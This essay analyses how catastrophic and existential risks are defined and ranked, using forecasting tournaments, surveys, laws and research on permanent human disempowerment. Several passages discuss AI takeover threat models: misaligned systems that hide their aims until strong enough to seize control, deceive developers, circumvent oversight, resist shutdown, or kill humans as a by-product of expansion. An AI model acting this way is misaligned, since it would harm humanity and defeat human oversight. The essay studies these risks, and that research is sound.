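One criticism of low thresholds is that they draw safety work towards misuse. Among events that kill 50 people, attacks are probably far more common than takeovers, and a company with a legal duty to assess such events will assign its staff to the most likely cases. The company also has better tools for assessing misuse. A tester can measure whether a model helps a novice to grow a virus, but it's much harder to measure whether a model would seize power if it had the chance.

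Company practice does lean this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most frameworks concentrated on risks named in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and scored near zero on looking for unknown ones. Measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies typically offered research directions instead. At worst, the laws might entrench this pattern. They can't have started it, because Anthropic had a framework in 2023 and more companies published theirs after a summit in Seoul in 2024, before either state had legislated.

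Stelling and colleagues define a complete risk tolerance as one that states both how severe a harm is and how probable a company will allow it to be. Every company they assessed scored below 25% on defining one, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without making them measurable. OpenAI's figure of thousands of casualties is clearer, but it doesn't include a probability. In practice, companies more often base their decisions on capability thresholds, which require certain protections to be in place before release if a model can do some dangerous thing.

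Where companies do use a threshold in the thousands, it excludes most of what people ordinarily call terrorism. Of the attacks that Clauset and Woodard studied, only 9/11 would meet it. The threshold still covers large biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, along with any takeover that involves serious violence.

Defenders of low thresholds can reply that a law can act only on small, early events. Nobody can prosecute a company after human extinction, but a report that a model has deceived its developers reaches the government while people can still respond. SB 53 also targets misalignment directly in other ways. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and their frameworks must address models that circumvent oversight.

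This reply works well for epidemics and cyberattacks, because large ones grow by the same process as small ones and a defence against small ones often helps against large ones, and vice versa. For takeover, the reply works only if warning signs come first and developers notice them. If a misaligned system waited until it was strong enough to take over, developers would have no small disasters to learn from. The low threshold therefore seems harmless, and even useful, so long as the reporting rules don't depend on it. The FRONTIER Act is better designed than the state laws in this respect.

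The EU code avoids the problem because it does not use a death count. Chin lists its named risks as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code's criteria for selecting risks also include speed, knock-on effects and whether the harm is "difficult or impossible to reverse". No other legal or company text in the table gives recoverability such an explicit role. Without a death count, however, the code is vague, and two companies could read the same words and stop at very different points.

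### The research thresholds

A threshold of several million deaths excludes nearly all accidents and terrorist attacks, but still includes pandemics, nuclear war and violent takeovers. Chin's definition also covers severe disruption of the global social and political order. That would include a takeover that killed nobody, and might also include a worldwide depression.

The 10% threshold is far stricter. Only the two worst plagues on Steinhardt's list would meet it, and the Second World War, which killed about 3% of humanity, would not. The five-year window also excludes deaths that accumulate slowly. If hunger and conflict together killed 1% of the remaining population every year for 20 years, about 18% would die, but never more than 5% in any five-year period. A forecaster who expects a quick, bloodless takeover cannot record that expectation in this question.

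If extinction is defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, at most one person in 1.6 million is still alive. Even a war that kills 99% of humanity would not qualify. The events that could meet this definition are mainly a deliberate attempt to kill everyone, an extraordinarily lethal pathogen, or a takeover by AI systems with no use for people. Calling humanity extinct while a few thousand people survive is slightly inaccurate, but it means forecasters don't have to guess whether anyone is alive in a bunker or on a remote island.

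Unrecoverable collapse was an attempt to account for recovery again. According to Jhrosenberg, the researchers at first wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, but after interviews with experts they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential. They settled on two quantities that are measurable in principle, world output and population. The collapse must begin before 2100, and for at least a million consecutive years either world output must stay below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population must stay below 1 million.

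The definition is precise, but it leaves out a great deal. Neither a dark age of 900,000 years (about 36,000 generations) nor a permanent, prosperous dictatorship would qualify. Suppose an AI system killed more than 99.9% of humanity, leaving 2 million people. It then kept them and their descendants in comfort forever, but with no say in anything, while its factories produced far more than the world does today. This would not count as an existential catastrophe, because population and output would both be above the definition's limits.

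The institute's researchers knew that their questions missed cases like this and asked for suggestions on how to define AI takeover separately. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the definition would need to cover both AI systems that nobody intended as humanity's successors and intended successors that turned out to be badly misaligned. One test was whether the people who appointed these successors would later wish they had kept control. Greenblatt thought it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complex.

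## From catastrophe to extinction: what forecasters expect

A source's extinction-to-catastrophe ratio is its probability of causing extinction (the death of nearly everyone) divided by its probability of causing a catastrophe (the death of a tenth of humanity). If a source has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.05% chance of causing extinction, the ratio is 1%. Anyone who forecasts both probabilities has therefore also estimated how often a catastrophe from that source would lead to extinction. A source with a low ratio can rank first for catastrophe but much lower for extinction.

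The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the source of the 10% threshold, produced the fullest set of forecasts at both levels. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and related subjects. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages. Participants made their own forecasts and wrote out their reasons, then debated both in teams. By the last stage, they had seen other people's forecasts and tried to change each other's minds.

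It is hard to reward people for accurate forecasts about 2100, and they can't be rewarded after human extinction. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest scored highest. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it doesn't penalize mistakes that everyone shares.

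The forecasts are also old. They closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most of the recent progress in AI.

### Nuclear war leads, then AI does

The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The questions about pathogens come from a separate survey in which participants did not discuss their forecasts, because the institute's funders worried that debating how to kill everyone with a virus might produce ideas that could help someone do it.

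| Source | 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Non-human causes such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction, and 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens.

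One explanation is that bombs and diseases leave survivors in remote places, while a hostile AI system could go looking for them. But Hadshar reports that the tournament's sceptics thought remoteness could protect people from AI too, because millions live so remotely that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. The ratio in the asteroid row is also fairly high, even though asteroids don't seek out survivors, because an impact big enough to kill 800 million people has a reasonable chance of being big enough to kill almost everyone.

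Whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher depends on the date as well as the severity threshold. For the period up to 2030, superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.001% chance of causing extinction and AI 0.0001%, so nuclear war ranked higher for both catastrophe and extinction. For the period up to 2050, they ranked AI higher for extinction, at 0.03% against 0.01%. The ratio of AI's extinction risk to its catastrophe risk rose from 1% for 2030 to 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100, presumably because forecasters expected later systems to be more capable. If capable systems arrive earlier than they expected, the ratio may rise earlier too.

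Forecasters agree less about which risk is second most likely to cause extinction than about which is most likely. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to end humanity. Ord ranked them the other way, estimating the risk over a century at 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war, a 33-fold difference. He was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, but that can hardly explain the whole disagreement, since nuclear war could also cause a collapse.

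### The experts disagree about different things

The tournament's AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of 25%. Both probabilities are far higher than the superforecasters', but the ratio isn't much higher than their 18%. The two groups disagreed mostly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and much less about how likely one is to end in extinction.

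The pattern was reversed for engineered pathogens. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the biorisk experts gave a 3% chance of catastrophe, about four times the superforecasters' figure, and a 1% chance of extinction, 100 times the superforecasters' figure. The experts' ratio of extinction to catastrophe is therefore 33%, against the superforecasters' 1%. On these numbers, an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be slightly more likely than an AI catastrophe to lead to extinction, so the apparently clear contrast in the table above between survivable pandemics and unsurvivable AI disappears.

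The experts give AI a higher probability than the other source for both catastrophe (12% to 3%) and extinction (3% to 1%), so the two sources don't switch order in their forecasts. For extinction, the experts' ratio of 3 to 1 is much smaller than the superforecasters' 38 to 1.

Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, down from fourteen who had answered the same questions before the tournament. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so it could change a lot if one or two people changed their minds. The institute also recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams expects them to be more worried than the people at an ordinary health security conference. About 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI, which is still a small group.

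The superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens isn't reliable either. Their median forecast for extinction fell roughly tenfold between the surveys before and after the tournament, while their forecast for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. The same people would therefore have given a much higher ratio of extinction to catastrophe a few months earlier. Williams checked whether dropouts explained the fall and found that they didn't.

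A third forecast, made during the main tournament, helps locate the disagreement. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and biorisk experts gave 10.25%. Each group's exceedance curve now has three points, at roughly 80 million, 800 million and 8 billion deaths. The superforecasters' probability falls fivefold between the first two points and 80-fold between the last two. The experts' probability falls about threefold each time, consistent with a power law with an exponent of about 0.5. So the superforecasters seem to have thought that the last survivors of a plague would be extremely hard to kill, while the experts' forecasts don't reflect that difficulty.

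The experts' answers also seem inconsistent with each other. They thought extinction was 100 times as likely as superforecasters did, yet they expected fewer large biological attacks. Their median forecast for the number of attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other groups, while superforecasters expected about 0.19 in total. This may be partly because the attack questions stop in 2050 and the extinction question runs to 2100. Williams suggests that the experts may also have been thinking of routes that the attack questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose.

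### Other pairs of forecasts

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, asked its users for something very close to the ratio. They first estimated the chance that a given source would kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, and then the chance that, if this happened, the population would fall by at least 95% within 25 years.

In September 2023 the site's forecasts for AI were 6.16% for catastrophe and 3.39% for near-extinction, so near-extinction was 55% as likely as catastrophe. That ratio was about 5% for engineered pathogens (1.52% and 0.07%) and 2% for nuclear war (2.86% and 0.06%). The near-extinction forecast for AI was therefore about 48 times the forecast for engineered pathogens and about 56 times the forecast for nuclear war. AI also had the highest catastrophe forecast, though its lead had been modest in June 2022, when the forecasts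 were 3.06% for AI, 2.21% for pathogens and 1.87% for nuclear war.

A 95% fall would still leave about 400 million people, so these ratios overstate the chance of literal extinction. Correcting for that requires guessing the chance that the survivors die out, which may differ between sources. A plague leaves buildings, machines and farmland intact, while a nuclear war damages all three and perhaps the climate too. If a quarter of near-extinctions by plague became complete, and half of those by nuclear war, both ratios would be about 1% and the apparent gap between pathogens and nuclear war would disappear. Applying the same quarter to AI would give a ratio of 14%, although it isn't obvious that survivors of an AI attack would do as well as survivors of a disease that has stopped spreading.

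Metaculus has its own weakness, because forecasters who say extinction is impossible would not be alive to lose points if they were wrong. Some users have joked on the site about using this strategy, and it is hard to know how many do.

The ratio for AI was even higher, at 100%, in a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In the figures Hadshar collected from it, respondents gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 and the same chance that it would cause extinction. This means respondents thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would also kill everyone else, much like the flat takeover line in the earlier invented example.

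Some published pairs of numbers can't be used this way at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and do something like $1 trillion of damage:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe was 5%. Dividing that by his estimate for the lower threshold gives about 36%. Forecasting tables often print the numbers side by side, but this result isn't comparable with 18% or 55%, because the lower threshold is measured in dollars and an existential catastrophe doesn't require any deaths.

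### The Lancet study of 2026

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a ranking of 17 threats to health this century. It put two in a separate category because they could cause extinction: malicious use of AI, and nuclear war followed by famine. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because it was too early to quantify the risk.

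The *Lancet* study puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traced both figures to the 2022 tournament, so the study doesn't provide a separate estimate. Readers who see the 3% in both *The Lancet* and a tournament write-up could easily mistake it for two findings.

The figures are also a poor match for the commission's category, which is malicious use. The tournament asked about extinction from AI of any kind, and its teams discussed misaligned systems that resist being shut down or use up resources people need to live. According to 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a Chinese news article, the only route to extinction the commission describes is a biological weapon made with AI's help. The closest estimate from the same superforecasters is 0.01%, for engineered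 pathogens, which is about one-fortieth of the 0.4%.

The commission based its main ranking on disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. For each threat, it modelled a best and a worst plausible future between 2025 and 2100 and took the difference as the loss that good policy could avoid. That loss was about 10.4 billion DALYs for malicious AI, 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict and 23.1 billion for obesity, which exceeded the other two combined.

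So a threat that can't cause extinction ranks above both of the threats that can. This ranking is legitimate for a health ministry deciding where to spend money, but it doesn't show which threat could end humanity. 凤凰网 confuses the two when its headline describes AI as more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity, because AI's 11% lead over nuclear conflict is in avoidable ill health.

These totals are far below the loss from extinction. If the average person alive today has 40 years left, the death of all 8 billion would mean losing roughly 300 billion life-years, about 30 times the 10.4 billion for malicious AI. That figure must therefore be either an average over many futures in which most people survive or the loss from a much smaller disaster. Readers can't calculate the chance of extinction or a ratio from it.

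### How a ratio can mislead

Dividing one median by another does not give the median of people's own ratios. Suppose three people forecast as follows:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

The median forecasts are 2% for catastrophe and 0.1% for extinction, a ratio of 5%. But two of the three forecasters believe the ratio is 1%, and none believes it is 5%. The tournament's 18% for AI could be misleading in the same way, either too high or too low. It is better to ask directly about extinction given a catastrophe, as Metaculus did for near-extinction.

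Medians for separate causes also may not add up to the total. The five superforecaster medians for extinction in the first table sum to 0.47%, but the same group put the total risk of extinction at 1%. The gap of 0.53 percentage points is larger than the median for AI. Part of it may come from causes the tournament didn't ask about, and part arises because the median forecaster differs from question to question.

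The choice of forecasters matters even more. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. These 16 people gave AI a 1.82% chance of causing a catastrophe, close to the 2.13% of superforecasters as a whole, but only a 0.088% chance of causing extinction. Their ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk is about 5%, compared with 18% for the whole group. The five best-scoring AI experts gave 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, a ratio of 8%.

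These lower ratios are not necessarily the best ones. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. However, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about its long-run risks. Four months of argument, with money for persuading people, barely changed either side's views.

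The form of the question can also affect the answers. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed to the institute's experiment on the general public. When the institute asked for the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, the answers were about a million times lower than when it asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader answered that a millionfold effect could shrink a great deal and still matter, which seems right.

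A change of format would not change the ratio of extinction to catastrophe if it lowered both forecasts by the same factor, but the smaller forecast is probably less stable because people have less experience of 0.01% risks than of 2% risks. If asking for odds halved the superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe and cut the one for AI extinction tenfold, the ratio would drop from 18% to under 4%.

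Double counting is a problem, but better questions could mostly fix it. Tournament teams listed biological weapons among the ways AI might kill everyone, and the biorisk experts may have counted pathogens released by AI.

The effect on the pathogen ratio could be large, because a plague that an AI system designs to wipe people out is the kind that might kill everyone. Suppose such cases made up half a percentage point of the biorisk experts' 1% for extinction. Excluding them from both forecasts would leave a 2.5% chance of catastrophe and a 0.5% chance of extinction, lowering the ratio from 33% to 20%. Whether to exclude them depends on the purpose. Someone planning vaccine factories should include them, while someone comparing misuse with misalignment has to assign each case to one or the other.

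### What the forecasters have got right and wrong

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock still helped run the tournament, and included many questions that would resolve early so that some forecasts could be checked.

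By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated progress in AI, especially superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts.

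The experts' forecasting record does not clearly justify trusting their higher estimates of AI risk more. On two other topics, cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, they were even more overoptimistic than superforecasters. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

The institute found that the correlations between people's accuracy so far and their views of long-run risk were all close to zero. People who had forecast well were about as worried about extinction as people who had forecast badly. Some long-run forecasts may still be better than others, but accuracy on 38 questions about matters like test scores and hydrogen prices can't identify which.

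The errors about AI still matter for the ranking, because the tournament's forecasters thought AI would be more dangerous if it came sooner. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked them to assume that cheap AI systems able to replace all human labour exist by 2070. The median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The institute didn't ask how the chance of a 10% catastrophe would change. If superforecasters had doubled their 2.13% for AI, the figure would have exceeded their 4% for nuclear war, and AI would have ranked first at both thresholds.

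## Permanent loss of control as a harm separate from death

Forecasts of deaths don't count an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive. Comparing sources by permanent disempowerment instead requires specifying what people lose, how many lose it, and what makes the loss permanent.

When humans permanently lose control, they lose influence over the long-run course of events. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) calls this disenfranchisement, meaning that AI systems, rather than humans, play the key role in deciding how civilisation develops. Bales distinguishes it from domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, and from incapacitation, in which people can no longer get food and shelter or build good lives. Someone who loses a job to a machine may be much worse off, but humanity as a whole still decides its long-run future.

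People can keep control of AI without supervising every machine. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people, through their institutions, can still shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates. Similarly, governments can ground a whole fleet of airliners even though hardly anyone can fly one.

The loss must also affect all or nearly all humans. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that it doesn't matter whether one AI system takes power or many do. Similarly, chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run today, even though no single person or institution rules it. Bales's condition is stricter, since humanity keeps its influence in his sense even if a single human dictator makes all the decisions.

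Loss of control is permanent when people have no realistic chance of ever regaining it, which is different from lasting a long time. Suppose people living under AI rule have a constant 0.1% chance per century of regaining control. Half of such regimes would end within about 70,000 years, and almost all within a million. If the chance instead starts at 1% but halves every century as the rulers entrench themselves, the chance that people ever regain control is only about 2%. The second regime is much closer to permanent, even though the initial chance of regaining control is ten times higher.

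How much influence people have now is therefore a poor guide to whether they will permanently lose control. A country under military occupation may have an excellent chance of regaining control of its affairs, even if it has almost no say in them now. A rich democracy that is automating its government may have plenty of influence but be likely to lose it.

### Testing the definition

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, argues that a likely outcome is humans living comfortably under AI rule. Superintelligent systems would have no use for human labour, so they would have no reason to exploit people as people exploit farm animals. If the systems cared about humanity even slightly, they could keep it alive and well with a tiny share of their resources, while taking nearly all of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach.

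These people are permanently disempowered if they can never change the arrangement, however pleasant their lives are. A commenter replied that the arrangement is fragile because AI systems that valued people a little less would let them die out, while systems that valued them a little more would share power. But people value pandas enough to preserve them and not enough to give them a say, so an outcome in which people survive without power isn't obviously unstable.

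**A handover that people voted for** is harder to classify. Every country might hold a fair referendum in which 80% of voters choose to let AI systems govern forever, with no right to take power back. Their consent may mean that this isn't domination, but it doesn't restore anyone's influence afterwards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On that view, the voters still have influence for as long as the systems carry out their wishes, but their great-grandchildren, who may want something else, have none. The handover therefore counts as permanent disempowerment of later generations unless the systems would give power back on request.

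A regime that falls after a thousand years doesn't count as a permanent loss of control, although about 40 generations would live and die under it. Someone living in its 500th year couldn't know whether it would ever fall. Its fall might also restore less than people had lost. If the rulers had sent ships to claim other star systems, the rebels might win back Earth but nothing beyond it.

Under **slow dependence on AI**, people lose control gradually, with no single moment at which it passes from them. Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. In their account, AI systems replace workers and then decision-makers, so people lose both their wages and their influence over the economy. AI-generated material increasingly shapes culture. Governments that no longer need their citizens' labour have less reason to represent them, and AI gives those governments more ways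 to influence what citizens believe. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making every AI system follow its developer's intentions would not be enough to stop this.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone would lose out. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still earn income from capital, and governments could tax the AI systems' earnings. The leaders of the dominant countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and they are few enough to coordinate. The essay guesses that disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

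The same essay also makes the best case it can for the other side. In its scenario, perhaps 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and those that use slightly misaligned systems do better. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing and come to prefer AI advisers that play down the danger, while the few who insist on honest advice fall behind.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that loss-of-control scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out protest, political conflict and changes of mind, any of which could reverse the trend. This is a serious gap in the argument that the loss would be permanent. However, people who resisted past technologies lived in societies that still needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. A general strike has little force if nobody needs the strikers' work, so history may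 make loss of control look easier to reverse than it would be.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. Decisive risks are abrupt, large-scale events such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Accumulative risks come from many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, which weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse that it can't recover from. This second path is slow, like Kulveit's scenario, but it ends with the economy breaking down, while in Kulveit's the economy may run perfectly well without people in charge of it.

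Kasirzadeh's disruptions lower Q in the earlier formula p × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance of avoiding a permanent loss after a catastrophe. A pandemic that a healthy society would recover from could then destroy a weakened one. Kasirzadeh also quotes Ord as reserving "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. An analyst following that usage strictly would leave out both slow paths.

### How the ranking changes

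Takeover ranks very high by this measure, although it isn't necessarily permanent. Bales suggests that AI systems might control people only while human labour was useful to them or human resistance could threaten them. More capable systems with limited aims might later leave people alone.

Structural risk also moves up the ranking, because of gradual disempowerment, while most accidents stay near the bottom. The plague that kills 2.7 billion people but leaves the survivors governing themselves counts for almost nothing by this measure, except through side effects such as a worker shortage that speeds up automation.

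In 2023 Christiano published estimates that show the same shift within one person's views. The table includes only deaths within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| AI takeover, whether or not most people die | 22% |
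| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| All irreversible damage to the future | 46% |

The estimated probability of mass deaths from takeover is 11%, only slightly higher than the 9% from other causes. For irreversible damage, the estimates are 22% for takeover, 9% for other mass deaths and 15% for a third group of outcomes, which includes permanent dystopias, unwise commitments and humanity "driving ourselves crazy". Most people are still alive in more than half of this 46% total.

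The total is 22 + 9 + 15, which means counting every non-takeover disaster that kills most people as irreversible. If free survivors recovered from half of them, the total would fall to about 41% and takeover's lead would grow. The dates also don't match exactly, because the 22% includes a 7% chance that later systems, built by AI, take over. Christiano called the numbers best guesses that changed from day to day, and advised readers to treat them as having half a significant figure.

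Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* finds a similar gap by a different method. It draws starting estimates for superhuman AI from comparable events, such as the effect of humans on other species and of past inventions on society. These estimates average roughly 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070, and 16% to 26% for AI control of the resources people now have. But the second range is mostly an expected share of resources. An expected share of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything, or a certainty that it controls a fifth and people keep the rest. Only the first would involve a takeover, so the gap between the ranges doesn't directly measure the chance of surviving under AI rule.

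### Surveys that ask about both at once

Several well-known surveys ask for a single probability that covers both extinction and disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, used three wordings of this question in 2023 and showed each respondent only one. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending a summit on existential security, and 59 agreed to share their answers.

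| Who answered | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | From future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers | From human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers | From future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 59 summit attendees | From any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

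The second wording covers less than the first, because any disaster caused by an inability to control AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances. Its median should therefore be no higher, but it was twice as high. The same gap appeared in 2022, so it probably isn't due to chance in who saw which question. Respondents may have given higher answers because the mention of loss of control brought a scenario to mind.

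The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the first wording to the audience at a Harvard event, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. People who attend such an event or a summit on existential security are more worried than most. The summit's question also wasn't limited to AI, and one attendee was thinking largely of nuclear war.

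A single probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment doesn't show how likely each one is. One person who answers 25% may mean a 24% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that people live on without power. Another may mean 2% and 23%. Their answers look identical, but they would rank AI risks very differently by deaths. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

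Attendees also disagreed about what the question meant. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. Another asked how much control most people have over their own time even now. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and some of that spread must come from differences like these.

Asking about extinction and permanent loss of control together avoids double counting, since dead people have no influence either. Surveys can separate the two outcomes by also asking the same people about extinction alone. The difference between each person's answers is their estimate of the chance that humans survive without power. Subtracting the tournament experts' 3% for extinction from the researchers' 5% for the combined outcome wouldn't work, because the two groups answered different questions about different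 periods.

### Is it too vague, or not clearly bad?

Some criticisms of the whole category are sound. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that arguments about AI seeking power rarely examine what "power" means. In a leading theorem on the subject, the word means the ability to achieve many different goals, which an AI system might want in order to help people. The paper also cites Bales's view that many kinds of disempowerment fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

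Careful versions of the argument already allow for this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) explains that Carlsmith treats the permanent disempowerment of humanity as one premise and the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe as another, so someone can accept the first and reject the second. Forecasters could also answer narrower questions, such as whether any human institution will be able to shut down or replace the most powerful AI systems in 2100. Their answers wouldn't settle whether a loss of control was permanent, but they would separate disagreements about what will happen from disagreements about what to call it.

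The objection that disempowerment may not be bad is harder to answer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Levels of Doom*, another forum essay, warns people who fear extinction not to argue about existential risk in general, because not everyone thinks disempowerment is undesirable.

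One reply is that permanent rule removes the means of correcting a mistake. Bales notes that people who want humanity to continue now make many decisions, and that disenfranchisement takes away this safeguard against extinction. Suppose AI rulers start out kind, but there is a 1% chance each century that their aims drift into something harmful. After 10,000 years, the chance that this has happened is 63%, and nobody can reverse it. This reply doesn't depend on valuing self-government for its own sake, but it does assume that people would be better than the AI systems at noticing and correcting such a change, which supporters of a handover dispute.

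## How many people an AI takeover would kill

AI takeover ranks near the top when risks are compared by permanent loss of control. Its rank by deaths or extinction also depends on how the AI systems treat people afterward. A takeover with a 10% chance of happening adds nothing to either measure if it would kill nobody, but adds 800 million expected deaths and a 10% chance of extinction if it would kill everyone. That chance of extinction is ten times what the tournament's biorisk experts gave for engineered pathogens.

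*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025) breaks the question into parts. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average and have a 25% chance of causing extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but the breakdown lets readers see which assumptions matter most.

Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual, to include changing people without their informed consent so much that they effectively become someone else. Uploading (scanning a brain and running it as software) counts as death only if the person would object to it on reflection. He defines extinction as a takeover leading to the death, in this sense, of every human within 300 years. If everyone were uploaded without objecting on reflection, and no living bodies remained, humanity would be extinct by Sienicki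 and Sienicki's biological definition but not by Greenblatt's.

### Three causes of death

**The takeover itself** could kill people because killing them helps the AI systems win or keep power. Failed attempts could also kill many. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most of humanity or almost nobody, and that weaker AI systems would probably kill more because they would find it harder to win otherwise. In cases where later industrial growth doesn't kill everyone, he guesses that the takeover kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

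**Industrial expansion** is the largest cause in his estimate. After winning, the AI systems might build factories and power plants so fast that they boil the oceans or strip the planet for materials. If they had no reason at all to keep people alive, everyone would die as a by-product. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they have at least a small reason, and a 20% chance that a small reason isn't enough:

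0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

That leaves people unprotected about 32% of the time. He then allows for a 30% chance that the systems care enough to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on human survival, which lowers the 20% to about 15% and the unprotected share to 28%. The systems might also not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

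The last possibility is that an AI has **active motives to kill**. Humans feature heavily in AI training data, so a system might develop strong and strange preferences about them. It might also harm people to threaten another powerful being that cares about them. Greenblatt considers both unlikely.

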